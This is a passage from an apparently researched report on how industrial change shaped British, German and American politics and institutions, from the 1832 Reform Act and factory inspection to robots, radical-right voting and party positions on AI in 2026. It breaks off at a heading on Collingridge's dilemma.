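Party advantage and personal interest also influenced the vote. The Whigs expected the new voters to support them, and Tory landowners controlled more rotten boroughs than Whig landowners did. MPs for the counties, which were due to gain seats, were 27 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than other MPs. But after adjusting for party, Aidt and Franck found that MPs whose own boroughs were about to disappear were no more likely than others to oppose it.

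Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) argue in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* that reform was a step towards stronger police forces. The English gentry had long refused to pay for professional police forces because they feared the king would use them against Parliament. An act of 1831 gave Parliament control of the government's civil spending, and the Reform Act weakened the hold of the king and his allies over elections. An act of 1835 then gave towns elected councils and required them to set up police forces. In 1837, police accounted for an average of 23% of spending in 81 towns that had set up forces the year before.

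On this account, people with property could combine concession with force, because the government gained taxpayers' consent to pay for force by giving them the vote. The order of events fits this argument but doesn't prove that the Whigs planned it. Parliament had also created London's Metropolitan Police in 1829, three years before the Reform Act. Cox and colleagues reply that doing so required special safeguards, which wider reform made unnecessary elsewhere.

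The threshing machine therefore contributed only modestly to the Reform Act. It caused some of the riots, the riots caused some of the electoral swing in 1831, and the election got the bill past one obstacle. The Whigs had wanted reform for years before the Swing riots, and Aidt and Franck believe Parliament would have reformed itself eventually, though not in 1832.

### The New Poor Law

The reformed Parliament limited children's work in factories in 1833 and made life harder for the rural poor a year later. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, or New Poor Law, cut relief sharply and pushed more of the people who needed it into workhouses. England was still spending less on relief in 1853 than in 1834, although its population had grown. In 1842, supporting a person in a workhouse cost 63% more than supporting a person at home, so the savings depended on discouraging people from asking for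 help.

The economists who drafted the law believed that generous relief made labourers idle, encouraged them to have children they could not support, and so created more poverty than it relieved. Clark and Page (2019), in *Welfare reform, 1834*, found no evidence of any of these effects. Before 1834 each parish largely set its own rules, and some were much more generous than others, so Clark and Page could compare them. One of their tests used farmland rents. If relief had been harming the workforce, land should have become noticeably more valuable in the parishes that had to cut relief the most. They compared rents from before the reform in about 2,200 rural parishes with tax valuations from 1842.

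The official inquiry that led to the law had also asked about the causes of the Swing riots. Of 410 cases, it attributed 300 to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. The law cut support for people with low wages or no work.

Extending the vote may not have caused the cuts, because Whigs and Tories had agreed before 1832 that the poor laws needed reform. But the new voters had property, and many of them paid the tax that funded relief. The theory of concession under threat could also explain the harsher policy. If voters had feared labourers mainly as possible allies of a discontented middle class, they had less to fear once the middle class had the vote and the towns had police. Parliament did not give most farm labourers the vote until 1884.

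## How industrial change creates lasting political divisions

New machines have harmed many groups of workers, but few of those groups have changed which parties people can vote for. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 left no party behind, but British factory workers helped create a lasting political division, which political scientists call a cleavage. In 1900 their unions helped found what is now the Labour Party, which still competes to govern the country.

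### Two revolutions and four divisions

The best-known theory of cleavages comes from *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (Lipset and Rokkan, 1967), which traces western Europe's parties to two upheavals. The national revolution, which began in France and built centralised states, and the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain, each produced two divisions.

| Upheaval | Division | What the sides fought over | Examples of parties |
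|---|---|---|---|
| National revolution | Centre and periphery | Language, religion and local self-rule | Irish nationalists in the United Kingdom |
| National revolution | State and church | Above all, who would control the schools | Catholic parties in Germany and the Netherlands |
| Industrial Revolution | Land and industry | Food prices, taxes and social status | Farmers' parties in the Nordic countries |
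| Industrial Revolution | Owners and workers | Wages, job security and working conditions | Labour, social democratic and communist parties |

Lipset and Rokkan found that farmers' economic interests led them to form their own parties only where cultural hostility between country and town made disputes over prices more bitter. This happened in the Nordic countries, where city officials and merchants had long dominated politics. French farmers won their grain tariffs without a major party of their own.

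The conflict between owners and workers made national party systems more alike, whereas the other three divisions had made them differ. Working-class parties appeared in every European country after the early waves of industrialisation, even though these countries had different rulers, religions and laws. This is some of the best political evidence for technological determinism. The parties also lasted. In the 1960s, most western party systems still reflected the divisions of the 1920s, despite fascism and a second world war.

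### Why some grievances last and others fade

In 1990 the political scientists Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair set out three conditions that a division must meet to count as a cleavage:

- **Social position:** people on each side share a place in society that gives them common interests.
- **Shared identity:** they think of themselves as a group and hold similar values.
- **Organisation:** parties, unions, churches or other bodies act on the group's behalf.

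Kriesi (2010), in *Restructuration of Partisan Politics and the Emergence of a New Cleavage*, lists Bartolini's names for conflicts that meet only two of the three conditions. A conflict without organisation is a social divide, one without a shared identity is a corporate divide, and one without a common social position is a political divide. The book *Cleavage Formation* treats identity as the link between social position and organisation, since people rarely act together just because they have similar jobs.

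Kriesi adds that a cleavage is more likely to form when people cannot easily leave their group. If employers reject a young man because of his foreign surname, he cannot solve the problem alone, so he may give up or join others in the same position. Someone who can find a better job elsewhere has less reason to do either.

This helps to explain why workers who lost their jobs to machines seldom founded lasting parties. Handloom weaving largely disappeared within a generation, and some farm labourers could look for work in manufacturing towns. Europe's labour parties drew most of their strength from the growing workforce in the new industries rather than from the workers those industries had displaced.

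### How factory workers came to have parties

A factory brought together hundreds of people with the same employer, hours and complaints, and many of them lived in the same streets. This made them easier to organise than farm labourers in scattered villages. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) points out that unions still tend to be stronger in large plants.

The order of events also helped new workers' parties. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, stress that the Industrial Revolution came decades before most people could vote. By the time workers got the vote, many already belonged to unions and saw themselves as a class, so a new party could appeal to an existing group.

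Lipset and Rokkan described four thresholds that a new movement must cross. British labour took 121 years to cross them all.

| Threshold | What the movement gains | When British labour crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | The right to organise and protest | 1824: Parliament repeals the ban on unions, though it restores some limits a year later |
| Incorporation | The vote | 1867 for many men in towns, 1884 for most farm labourers |
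| Representation | Its own members of parliament | 1906: Labour wins 29 seats, mostly where the Liberals had agreed not to compete |
| Majority power | The ability to change the law by winning an election | 1945: Labour wins its first majority |

Courts and governments affected the timing and character of these parties. In 1901 British judges ruled that a railway union had to pay for an employer's losses from a strike. The number of union members affiliated to the new party more than doubled within about two years, because unions now needed Parliament to change the law. In Germany, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, but socialists could still stand for election. Their share of the vote rose from about 8% to 20% during the ban and reached 35% in 1912.

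Lipset and Rokkan argue that repression led workers' movements to cut themselves off from the rest of society, with their own clubs, newspapers and beliefs. Labour parties that won power became more moderate and more open to other groups. Industrialization seems to have made workers' parties likely in Europe, while the way the state treated workers influenced how radical those parties became.

### Why the United States had no large socialist party

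By 1912 the United States was the world's largest industrial producer. It had big factories, violent strikes and a national union federation, but Eugene Debs, the Socialist candidate for president that year, won only 6% of the vote. No American socialist party has done better in a presidential election since.

One common explanation for why American workers did not form a major party of their own is that nearly all white men could vote before most factories existed. Workers therefore did not need a new party to win them the vote, and they joined existing parties that already had supporters in every class. Another explanation is that American elections put small parties at a disadvantage, since a candidate has to come first in a district to win a seat.

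Australia is a useful check on both explanations. Its largest colonies gave most men the vote in the 1850s, before they had much industry. Its lower house also used simple-majority voting in the early twentieth century, and wages were high there too. But after employers defeated several large strikes in the early 1890s, Australian unions founded labour parties, and Labor led a national government in 1904.

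American unions suffered similar defeats. In 1894 federal courts and troops broke a national railway strike. The American Federation of Labor nevertheless refused to found a party, preferring to bargain with employers and support friendly candidates from the two existing parties. American workers were also more divided by race, language and religion than Australian ones, which made a shared identity harder to build. The presidency was another obstacle, because it cannot be divided among parties. In *It Didn't Happen Here* (2000), Lipset and Gary Marks later attributed the lack of a labor party to a combination of causes, including the party system, ethnic divisions and the split between socialists and the main unions.

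The division between owners and workers eventually entered American politics through an existing party, the Democrats. In 1935 Democrats in Congress passed a law protecting the right to organise, and the new unions of factory workers became some of the party's most important allies. Industrialisation created a conflict between owners and workers in both the United States and Europe. Whether the conflict produced a new party depended on electoral rules, on what workers had in common besides their jobs, and on what union leaders decided.

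### Robots and the radical right

In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) tested whether automation still changes how people vote, using 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's exposure to industrial robots using much the same method as Acemoglu and Restrepo had used for American commuting zones, and compared regions only within the same country and election. Radical-right parties won an extra 1.8 percentage points of the vote in regions where exposure was one standard deviation higher. These parties' average share was 5.7%.

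Regional results cannot show which people changed their votes, so Anelli and colleagues also used surveys of about 98,000 voters. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because a car worker replaced by a robot may now be a cleaner. They therefore used each person's age, sex, education and region to estimate the job they would probably have had in the early 1990s. They combined this estimate with how easily machines could do that job and how fast robots were spreading in that person's country. One standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how they judged the threat to each occupation. Mainstream parties of the left and right tended to lose support, and left-wing parties that favoured protectionism did not clearly gain.

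Because this measure includes education, it could reflect values that less educated voters hold for other reasons. When Anelli and colleagues adjusted for people's occupations and values, the larger estimate fell by about a quarter. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the link also remained after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, and globalisation. These comparisons within countries are good evidence that robots changed how some people voted, but they do not show how much of the radical right's overall growth came from robots.

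*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in the 2016 American presidential election with Mitt Romney's in 2012 across 3,108 counties. It also estimated how much robot use had grown in each area's industries. The table compares a county more exposed to robots than three-quarters of counties with one more exposed than only one-quarter.

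| What the estimate adjusts for | Extra Republican gain in the more exposed county |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 points |
| Local unemployment and population, including age, race and education | 0.6 points |
| The same, plus types of industry, routine jobs, offshoring and Chinese imports | 0.8 points |
| The same, plus differences between states | 0.4 points |
| The same, with exposure predicted from each area's industries in 1980 | 0.9 points |

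Frey and colleagues used the last of these estimates to calculate how the election would have gone if exposure had grown 95% less. Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency by taking Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, though Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote. With the 0.4-point estimate, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton, and Trump would still have won with 290 electoral votes. The election was so close that many small influences could each have decided it.

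Trade is the main rival explanation, because Chinese imports also hurt manufacturing areas and other studies have linked them to votes for the radical right and for Trump. Adjusting for imports barely changed Frey and colleagues' result, partly because robots and imports mostly affected different industries. Voters may find it harder to separate the effects of trade and automation. Anelli and colleagues cite evidence that people favour protection from foreign competition even when technology caused the job losses. In 2016, Trump hardly mentioned technology but promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had often taken over.

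Immigration is harder to separate from automation. In one experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, people deciding whom to lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was general restructuring. Automation may therefore change votes partly by increasing hostility to immigrants, and a study that adjusts for that hostility could understate automation's effect. But people also oppose immigration for reasons unrelated to automation.

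Robots may have weakened the organisations that once turned such grievances into support for the left. Agnolin and colleagues estimated union membership by region in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, the share of workers in unions fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Employment had moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones, while workers had not clearly become less willing to join. Piero Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he and his co-authors suspected the decline of unions partly explained why people harmed by automation had turned to the right. The later study by Agnolin and colleagues supports the idea that robots weaken unions, but it does not test whether weaker unions changed votes.

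### What parties say about AI and work

Parties began to disagree about AI before it had caused large job losses. For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (September 2026), Chueri and Törnberg collected more than 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work and to classify what each speaker wanted. On a sample of 538 speeches, the model and a human reader agreed 98% of the time about whether a speech was relevant.

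In early 2026 still only about 1.7% of speeches mentioned AI or automation. A third of those connected it with work, up from less than a fifth in 2023. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 22% about regulating or restricting it, 21% about training, and only 2% about compensating people who lost out.

| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | What they mainly proposed |
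|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat, in about nine out of ten speeches that took a view | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Investment and adoption |
| Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats | Mostly an opportunity | Investment and adoption |
| Radical right | Mostly an opportunity | Investment and adoption |

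The radical right's position is surprising, since robots have pushed some workers towards these parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that its politicians talk about AI in terms they already use, such as national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. The largest group of calls for regulation concerned copyright and protection for media and the creative industries, while only 13% concerned topics such as software that manages workers, so the calls do not amount to a workers' programme.

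These speeches show parties' stated positions rather than government policy, and parties in power were more favourable to AI than those in opposition. In Bartolini's terms, the disagreement looks more like a political divide than a cleavage. Parties with different ideologies have taken opposing positions on AI, but no large social group yet identifies itself by how AI has affected it.

### AI in the American midterm elections

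Americans were pessimistic about AI before the November 2026 elections, but their views were not clearly divided by party. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports a February survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

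Politicians' positions also departed from the usual partisan divisions. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, proposed a large one-time tax on AI companies to give the public a share of their wealth. President Trump, a Republican, was preparing to discuss government ownership stakes with the heads of the same companies.

*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but AI was probably not the reason. The AI publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the issue did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured stronger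 safety rules did well. An issue can influence which candidates get money and what laws Congress considers without changing which party most people support.

Agreement between the parties may make it easier to pass a law, but it also makes a lasting political division less likely. Owners and workers remained opponents because they joined rival organisations and voted for rival parties. If most Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated, voters cannot express that wish just by choosing a party.

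### Which divisions AI could create

AI could divide people in at least three ways, but in late 2026 none of these divisions clearly meets all of Bartolini and Mair's conditions.

| Possible division | Social position | Shared identity | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI and people who live by their work | Clear at the extremes, but many workers own shares through pensions | Weak, since the people at risk range from clerks to programmers | Unions, which cover few of the office workers at risk |
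| Exposed and protected occupations | Unclear, because measures of exposure disagree | Strong in some professions, such as nursing | Strong in a few occupations |
| Places with data centres and the rest of the country | Clear, because neighbours share the noise and the strain on power and water | Strong locally | Residents' groups and local campaigns |

The division between owners and workers has an advantage because parties and unions are already organised around it. Garekar reports that the main American union federation wants guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. But she notes that AI's job losses are scattered, whereas factory closures devastated whole towns in the Midwest. An accountant and a call-centre worker who lose their jobs to the same AI model may never meet, and each may blame their own employer.

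Workers in well-organised occupations can protect themselves, which may divide them from other workers. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 American nurses, insists that hospitals get union approval before introducing any technology that affects patient care. Journalists at Politico won an arbitration case that forced its owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. Such victories could become a model for other workers or give protected workers less reason to support a wider movement.

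Opposition to data centres has spread fastest because people can see the buildings and their own electricity bills. It resembles Lipset and Rokkan's conflicts between centre and periphery, in which local people resist decisions made elsewhere. Garekar reports protest signs in towns around Philadelphia and says electricity bills have risen by as much as 267% over five years in some areas near data centres. But a local campaign may end when a company cancels the project or agrees to pay for the power. To become a lasting national division, the opposition would probably need a wider cause, such as energy prices or the power of technology companies.

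How AI develops could change these prospects. As long as people who lose work to AI can find similar jobs elsewhere, many will seek individual solutions, as Kriesi's argument predicts. If AI could do most jobs at low cost, far fewer people could avoid its effects by changing occupation, and accountants and call-centre workers would have more in common. That would still not determine which party they joined. In Europe, the radical left already describes AI as a threat to workers, but the radical right has won more of the voters harmed by robots and could change its position on AI if those voters demanded it.

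## How industrial societies built new governing institutions

Between 1802 and 1831, Parliament passed several laws to limit children's working hours in British cotton mills, but many mill owners ignored them. The limits began to have an effect after 1833, when the government appointed its own inspectors. Conflict over industrial change has often led to new laws, but a law does little until an institution has the money, staff and powers to carry it out. Britain's factory inspectorate, Germany's social insurance, and railway regulation and Social Security in the United States all developed within about a century.

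### Factory inspection in Britain

The first cotton mills ran on water power and often stood far from any town. Owners filled them with pauper children from parish workhouses, who worked for food and lodging. In 1784 a fever spread through mills at Radcliffe, near Manchester, and local magistrates asked a group of doctors to investigate. The doctors called for shorter hours for children under 14. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, notes that this was before the great expansion of factories. Sir Robert Peel, who owned a mill at Radcliffe, later became an MP and introduced the Act of 1802.

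| Act | Whom it mainly covered | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Parish apprentices in textile mills | Two visitors in each area, whom local magistrates chose |
| 1819 | All children in cotton mills | Magistrates, who could inspect a mill only after two witnesses swore that it was breaking the law |
| 1833 | Everyone under 18 in most textile mills | Four inspectors whom the king appointed |

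A House of Lords committee looked into the 1802 Act in 1819. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, many counties appointed visitors at first, but fewer did so over time, and the visitors rarely reported. Peel was one of the few mill owners who still registered with the magistrates. The 1819 Act led to only two prosecutions in its first six years. Some magistrates owned mills, and in 1825 Parliament barred them from hearing these cases.

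The groups that wanted a stronger law wanted it for different reasons. Tory MPs such as Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley had religious and humanitarian motives. Mill workers campaigned for a ten-hour day for children and hoped it would shorten their own, because adults could not run the machines without children's help. Some large owners wanted to stop smaller rivals from working through the night. Early in 1833 Sadler's parliamentary committee shocked the public by publishing workers' accounts of conditions in the mills. The Whig government then set up a royal commission and passed a bill of its own.

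The *Factories Act 1833* attributes the failure of earlier rules partly to a lack of officers "whose special Duty it was to enforce" them. It banned children under nine from working in the mills it covered, except silk mills, and limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 a week. Inspectors could enter a mill at any time while it was running, question people under oath and make binding regulations. They could also convict owners themselves and fine them £1 to £20, usually with no appeal. They reported to a minister twice a year. Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts* quotes the economist Howard Marvel, who dated the start of modern economic regulation to this decision to give enforcement to central government.

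The new system had large gaps. Four inspectors had to cover about 3,000 mills, and their assistants could enter a mill's office and schoolroom but not the rooms where children worked. An owner paid only one fine a day for each kind of offence, so overworking 50 children risked a fine of at most £20, or 8 shillings a child. Inspectors could also hardly check how long any one child had worked because, as *The Industrial Revolution* explains, the machines ran for longer than children's legal hours. Parliament let the assistants into the workrooms in 1844. In the early 1850s it fixed the hours between which women and children could work, so an inspector who found them in a mill in the evening had proof of an offence.

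Inspectors' reports show the number of children under 13 in textile mills falling from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) casts doubt on that fall. They matched children in the records of two large cotton firms with the 1851 census and found that the census had missed a third of them. After correcting for this undercount in cotton alone, they estimate that textiles still employed 58,000 children under 13.

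The early Acts clearly did not remove children from the mills, but Parliament had set out only to limit their hours. The children whom You and Tertzakian traced worked six and a half or seven hours a day and also went to school. Children's share of the factory workforce also fell, even if they numbered 58,000, because the workforce had grown by more than half since 1835.

### Social insurance in Germany

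German workers who fell ill lost their wages, and those hurt in a factory usually had to prove in court that the employer was at fault. Chancellor Bismarck's government took up these problems because it feared the socialists. Many people at the time already thought that its ban on socialist organisations had failed. Bismarck hoped to create "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed" (quoted in Kersting 2025, *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*).

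| Law | What it provided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1883: sickness | A doctor, medicine and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third |
| 1884: accidents | Treatment, and a pension for disabled workers or their survivors | Employers |
| 1889: old age and disability | A pension from the age of 70, or earlier for people unable to work | Workers and employers equally, with a state subsidy |

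Conservatives, National Liberals and the Catholic Centre party supported the sickness law. The socialists voted against it because they wanted something broader. Membership in a sickness fund was compulsory, and employers deducted workers' contributions from their pay. Workers elected most of the local funds' board members. Employers' associations ran the accident insurance and charged dangerous trades more, which gave them a reason to police safety.

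Kersting tested whether the sickness law weakened the socialists. About 35% of manual workers in Prussia, the largest German state, already had sickness insurance through their firm, trade or miners' guild. Coverage was about 60% in textiles but 18% in building and timber. The law therefore changed much more in some constituencies than in others. Kersting compared how these constituencies voted in seven elections from 1874 to 1890, adjusting for religion and the share of manual workers.

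The socialist vote rose more in constituencies where more people gained insurance. A one-standard-deviation difference in newly insured workers accounts for about 80% of the party's average rise between the elections just before and after the reform. These constituencies had followed similar trends before the law, which makes it more likely that the law caused the difference. Bismarck had told parliament that even this modest reform would not have happened without fear of social democracy, and socialist candidates quoted the remark to claim credit for the reform.

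Bismarck failed to win over the socialists' voters, but his social insurance system outlasted him, and their party gradually became involved in running it. By 1914, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008), tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies.

### Railway regulation in the United States

American farmers whose town had only one railway often paid more to ship grain a short distance than city merchants paid to ship goods farther between places with rival lines. Large shippers such as Standard Oil also received secret rebates. Several Midwestern states set maximum rates in the 1870s. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders, so only Congress could regulate them.

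Farmers, small merchants and independent oil producers wanted a national law to regulate railways. Some railway managers did too, because price wars were destroying their profits. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates, made railways publish them, and banned rebates. It set up a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints.

The Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce its orders, and the court could re-examine the evidence. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the Commission power to set rates. By 1905 the railways had won 15 of the 16 cases that reached the Supreme Court. For 19 years the Commission could investigate abuses but seldom stop them, until Congress gave it power to set maximum rates in 1906. Britain had taken 31 years after its first factory law to appoint its first factory inspectors.

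### Social Security

About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Many older people had lost their savings when banks failed, and few employers paid pensions. Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, won a huge following with a plan to pay $200 a month to everyone over 60. President Franklin Roosevelt's Democrats enlarged their majorities in Congress in the 1934 elections. In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which a government committee had drafted. The House approved it by 372 votes to 33.

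The US Social Security Act of 1935 created federal old-age pensions and paid for them with a tax of 1% of wages from workers and 1% from their employers. It also used a tax to persuade the states to set up unemployment insurance. Employers with at least eight workers owed the federal government a tax that reached 3% of their payroll, but they could subtract up to 90% of it if they paid into an approved state scheme. At the 3% rate, employers in a state with a taxable payroll of $100 million owed $3 million a year whether or not the state had a scheme, but a state with one could keep up to $2.7 million of this for its unemployed. Every state had a scheme by mid-1937.

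Both programmes excluded farm and domestic workers, and therefore about two-thirds of Black workers. Many historians attribute this to southern Democrats' desire to keep Black labour cheap and dependent. Others point to Treasury officials, who doubted they could collect tax from millions of small farms and households. Germany's sickness law had also excluded farm workers, which suggests that administrative difficulty played some part. This does not rule out the racial motive, because southern votes were important to the Democrats in Congress.

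### Who wanted these institutions

Pressure from workers put most of these problems on the agenda, but workers seldom got the institutions they asked for. British mill workers wanted a ten-hour day and had to wait until 1847. German socialists voted against all three insurance laws. The American Federation of Labor opposed compulsory unemployment insurance until 1932 because it preferred union bargaining.

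Bismarck's wish to weaken the socialists best explains Germany's adoption of social insurance. Pressure to make concessions may also have helped to pass the Reform Act, but that act extended the vote, while Bismarck offered insurance to people who could already vote. Roosevelt also faced rivals with more radical plans, but the Depression would have been a strong reason to act even without them.

Employers influenced the details more than the decision to act. German industrialists helped shape the accident law because they preferred predictable contributions over lawsuits. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that American railways were the main supporters of federal regulation. They welcomed a law against rebates in 1903, but they also spent years fighting the Commission in court. Marvel similarly argued that British owners of steam-powered mills supported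 a limit on hours because it would stop their water-powered rivals from working long hours to make up time lost in a drought. But the 1833 Act let water mills recover up to three hours a week, which weakens the argument.

Employers who already bear a cost have the clearest reason to want a law that makes their competitors bear it too. About a third of Prussia's manual workers had sickness insurance before Bismarck made it compulsory, and some large British mills had already given up night work.

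Governments also copied one another. Innes writes that British factory laws became models for other parts of the world. Prussia limited children's factory work in 1839, when it had far fewer factories than Britain. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, visited Germany in 1908 to study its social insurance, and Parliament passed a British version in 1911. Copying can save a country years of experiment, but it does not explain why the United States, where reformers knew the German system well, waited until 1935 to create a national program.

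### Polanyi's double movement

Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, thought such differences mattered less than the pattern countries shared. *The Great Transformation* (1944) describes a "double movement". Governments first extend markets to labour, land and money, which nobody originally produced for sale. Unrestricted markets then do so much damage to people's lives that groups from many classes demand protection. Polanyi's best evidence is that Britain, Germany and France passed similar laws on factories and accidents although they had very different governments. He concluded that governments had created free markets deliberately, but had passed these protective laws as a practical response to shared problems rather than to carry out any ideology.

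Critics reply that a need for protection does not create an institution to provide it. British doctors described the harm to mill children 49 years before Parliament appointed inspectors, and the theory doesn't explain why it took that long. Polanyi counted tariffs as well as factory laws as protection, and even treated fascism as a response to the failure of markets. If nearly every intervention fits the theory, evidence against it is hard to imagine. The theory also overlooks conflicts within society. Germany's grain tariffs, for example, protected landowners by making workers pay more for bread.

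### Perez's cycle of installation and deployment

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, offers a more definite timetable. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, she lists five technological revolutions, which began in the 1770s (mechanised industry), the 1830s (steam and railways), the 1870s (steel and electricity), the 1910s (oil and mass production) and the 1970s (computing). Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides each one into three parts:

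1. **Installation:** investors pour money into the new technology, old industries decline and inequality grows. Perez writes that "the state gets out of the way" in these years.
2. **Crisis:** a financial crash and political unrest create pressure for reform.
3. **Deployment:** new institutions spread the technology and its gains more widely, as the welfare state did after 1945.

Social Security fits this sequence well, since it followed the crash of 1929. But by the dates in Perez's book, the British inspectorate, German insurance and the Interstate Commerce Commission all began during installation periods. Britain's Public Health Act of 1848 fits better, because she dates the crisis of the railway age to 1848–50. Five revolutions are also a very small sample for deriving a law, especially when their starting dates are chosen in hindsight.

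When to expect new institutions for AI depends on which technological revolution it belongs to. Perez places AI within the computing revolution because it depends on microprocessors and the internet, and she compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. On that view, new institutions are already due, but if AI is the start of a sixth revolution, her sequence would put several turbulent decades before them. She likewise treats electricity as part of a revolution based on steel, though most economists count it as a general-purpose technology in its own right.

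### Measuring institutional lag

Institutional lag is the time between when a technology's harms become widespread and when an institution is able to deal with them. Few records show when a harm became widespread, so historians have to use another starting date. The table compares three possible starting dates.

| Institution | From invention | From widespread use | From first documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
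| British factory inspectors, 1833 | 64 years (1769: first rural textile mills) | 8 years (1825: steam begins to spread through textiles) | 49 years (1784: doctors report on mill children) |
| German accident insurance, 1884 | 100 years (1784: first mechanised cotton mill in Germany) | 34 years (about 1850: rapid industrial growth begins) | 13 years (1871: a law makes some employers liable for accidents) |
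| Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887 | 57 years (1830: an early American railway opens) | 18 years (1869: a line crosses the continent) | 13 years (1874: a Senate committee reports on railway rates) |
| Social Security, 1935 | 22 years (1913: Ford's assembly line) | 16 years (1919: electricity provides half of factory power) | 25 years (1910: Massachusetts reports on its elderly poor) |

The date of the first mills comes from the economic historian Tuttle. The three later institutions appear to arrive faster and faster when measured from invention, but neither of the other columns shows a steady trend. Later technologies spread sooner, which shortens the lag from invention even if governments respond no faster to harm.

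The date of widespread use is the hardest of these to fix. If it begins with steam's productivity gains, which Kishtainy dates to after 1830, the British lag falls from eight years to three. Doctors, however, had described the harm to children nearly half a century earlier. For Social Security, even the choice of which technology to measure from is unclear, because old people were poor before factories had electricity and the immediate cause of the Act was a slump.

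The end date matters as much. Measured from documented harm, Britain's lag is 18 years if it ends with the Act of 1802 and 49 if it ends with the inspectors of 1833. The American railway lag is 13 years if it ends in 1887 and 32 if it ends in 1906, when the Commission gained the power to set rates. The later dates are better for judging how soon people received any protection.

### How far welfare states converged

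By about 1950 nearly every rich country had public programmes for old age and workplace accidents, whether it was a monarchy or a republic and whether its unions were strong or weak. The obvious explanation is industrialisation, which left families dependent on wages that stopped when a worker was ill, injured or old. It also made countries rich enough to pay for insurance, and large employers made contributions easier to collect.

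Industrialisation is a much weaker explanation for when each country acted. Germany had national sickness insurance 28 years before Britain, which had industrialised first. Denmark, still largely a farming country, had public pensions by 1891. In a 1981 comparison of western European countries, Peter Flora and Jens Alber found that monarchies with weak parliaments tended to introduce social insurance earlier than parliamentary democracies.

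The programmes also differed in who received help and who paid for it. Germany insured workers through contributions from wages. Denmark, and from 1908 Britain, used general taxation to pay pensions to old people with low incomes. Sweden set up a pension for nearly everyone in 1913. The economic historian Peter Lindert estimates that in 1930 Germany spent about 5% of its national product on social programmes, Britain a little over 2%, and the United States, the richest of the three, less than 1%. The United States introduced public health insurance for people over 65 in 1965 and has never extended it to everyone.

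These differences were still large in 1980. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen scored 18 rich countries on how well people could live without relying on the market, judging by their pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefits. He grouped welfare states into three types:

- **Liberal**, such as the United States, which scored 13.8: modest benefits, often only for the poor, with private insurance for others.
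- **Conservative**, such as Germany, which scored 27.7: insurance linked to a person's job and earnings.
- **Social democratic**, such as Sweden, which scored 39.1: generous benefits for nearly everyone.

All three countries had cars, electricity and large factories, so technology cannot explain much of the gap between them. Esping-Andersen traced it to political alliances. In Sweden, a deal between the workers' and farmers' parties in the 1930s helped keep the Social Democrats in power for decades. The Social Democrats later won middle-class support by extending good benefits to office workers. In Germany, conservatives and the Catholic Church shaped a system that preserved differences of rank between occupations. Once millions of people had paid into such a system, no government could easily replace it, so the decisions of the 1880s and 1930s still limited what politicians could do fifty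 or a hundred years later.

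## What advance preparation has achieved

Britain appointed factory inspectors 49 years after doctors first reported on the harm to mill children. In principle, a government could shorten such delays by preparing before a disruption. Governments have prepared for oil revenue, returning soldiers, foreign competition and automation, with very uneven results. Two theories from the 1980s help explain why, one about what officials can know in advance and the other about when politicians are willing to act.

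### Collingridge's dilemma

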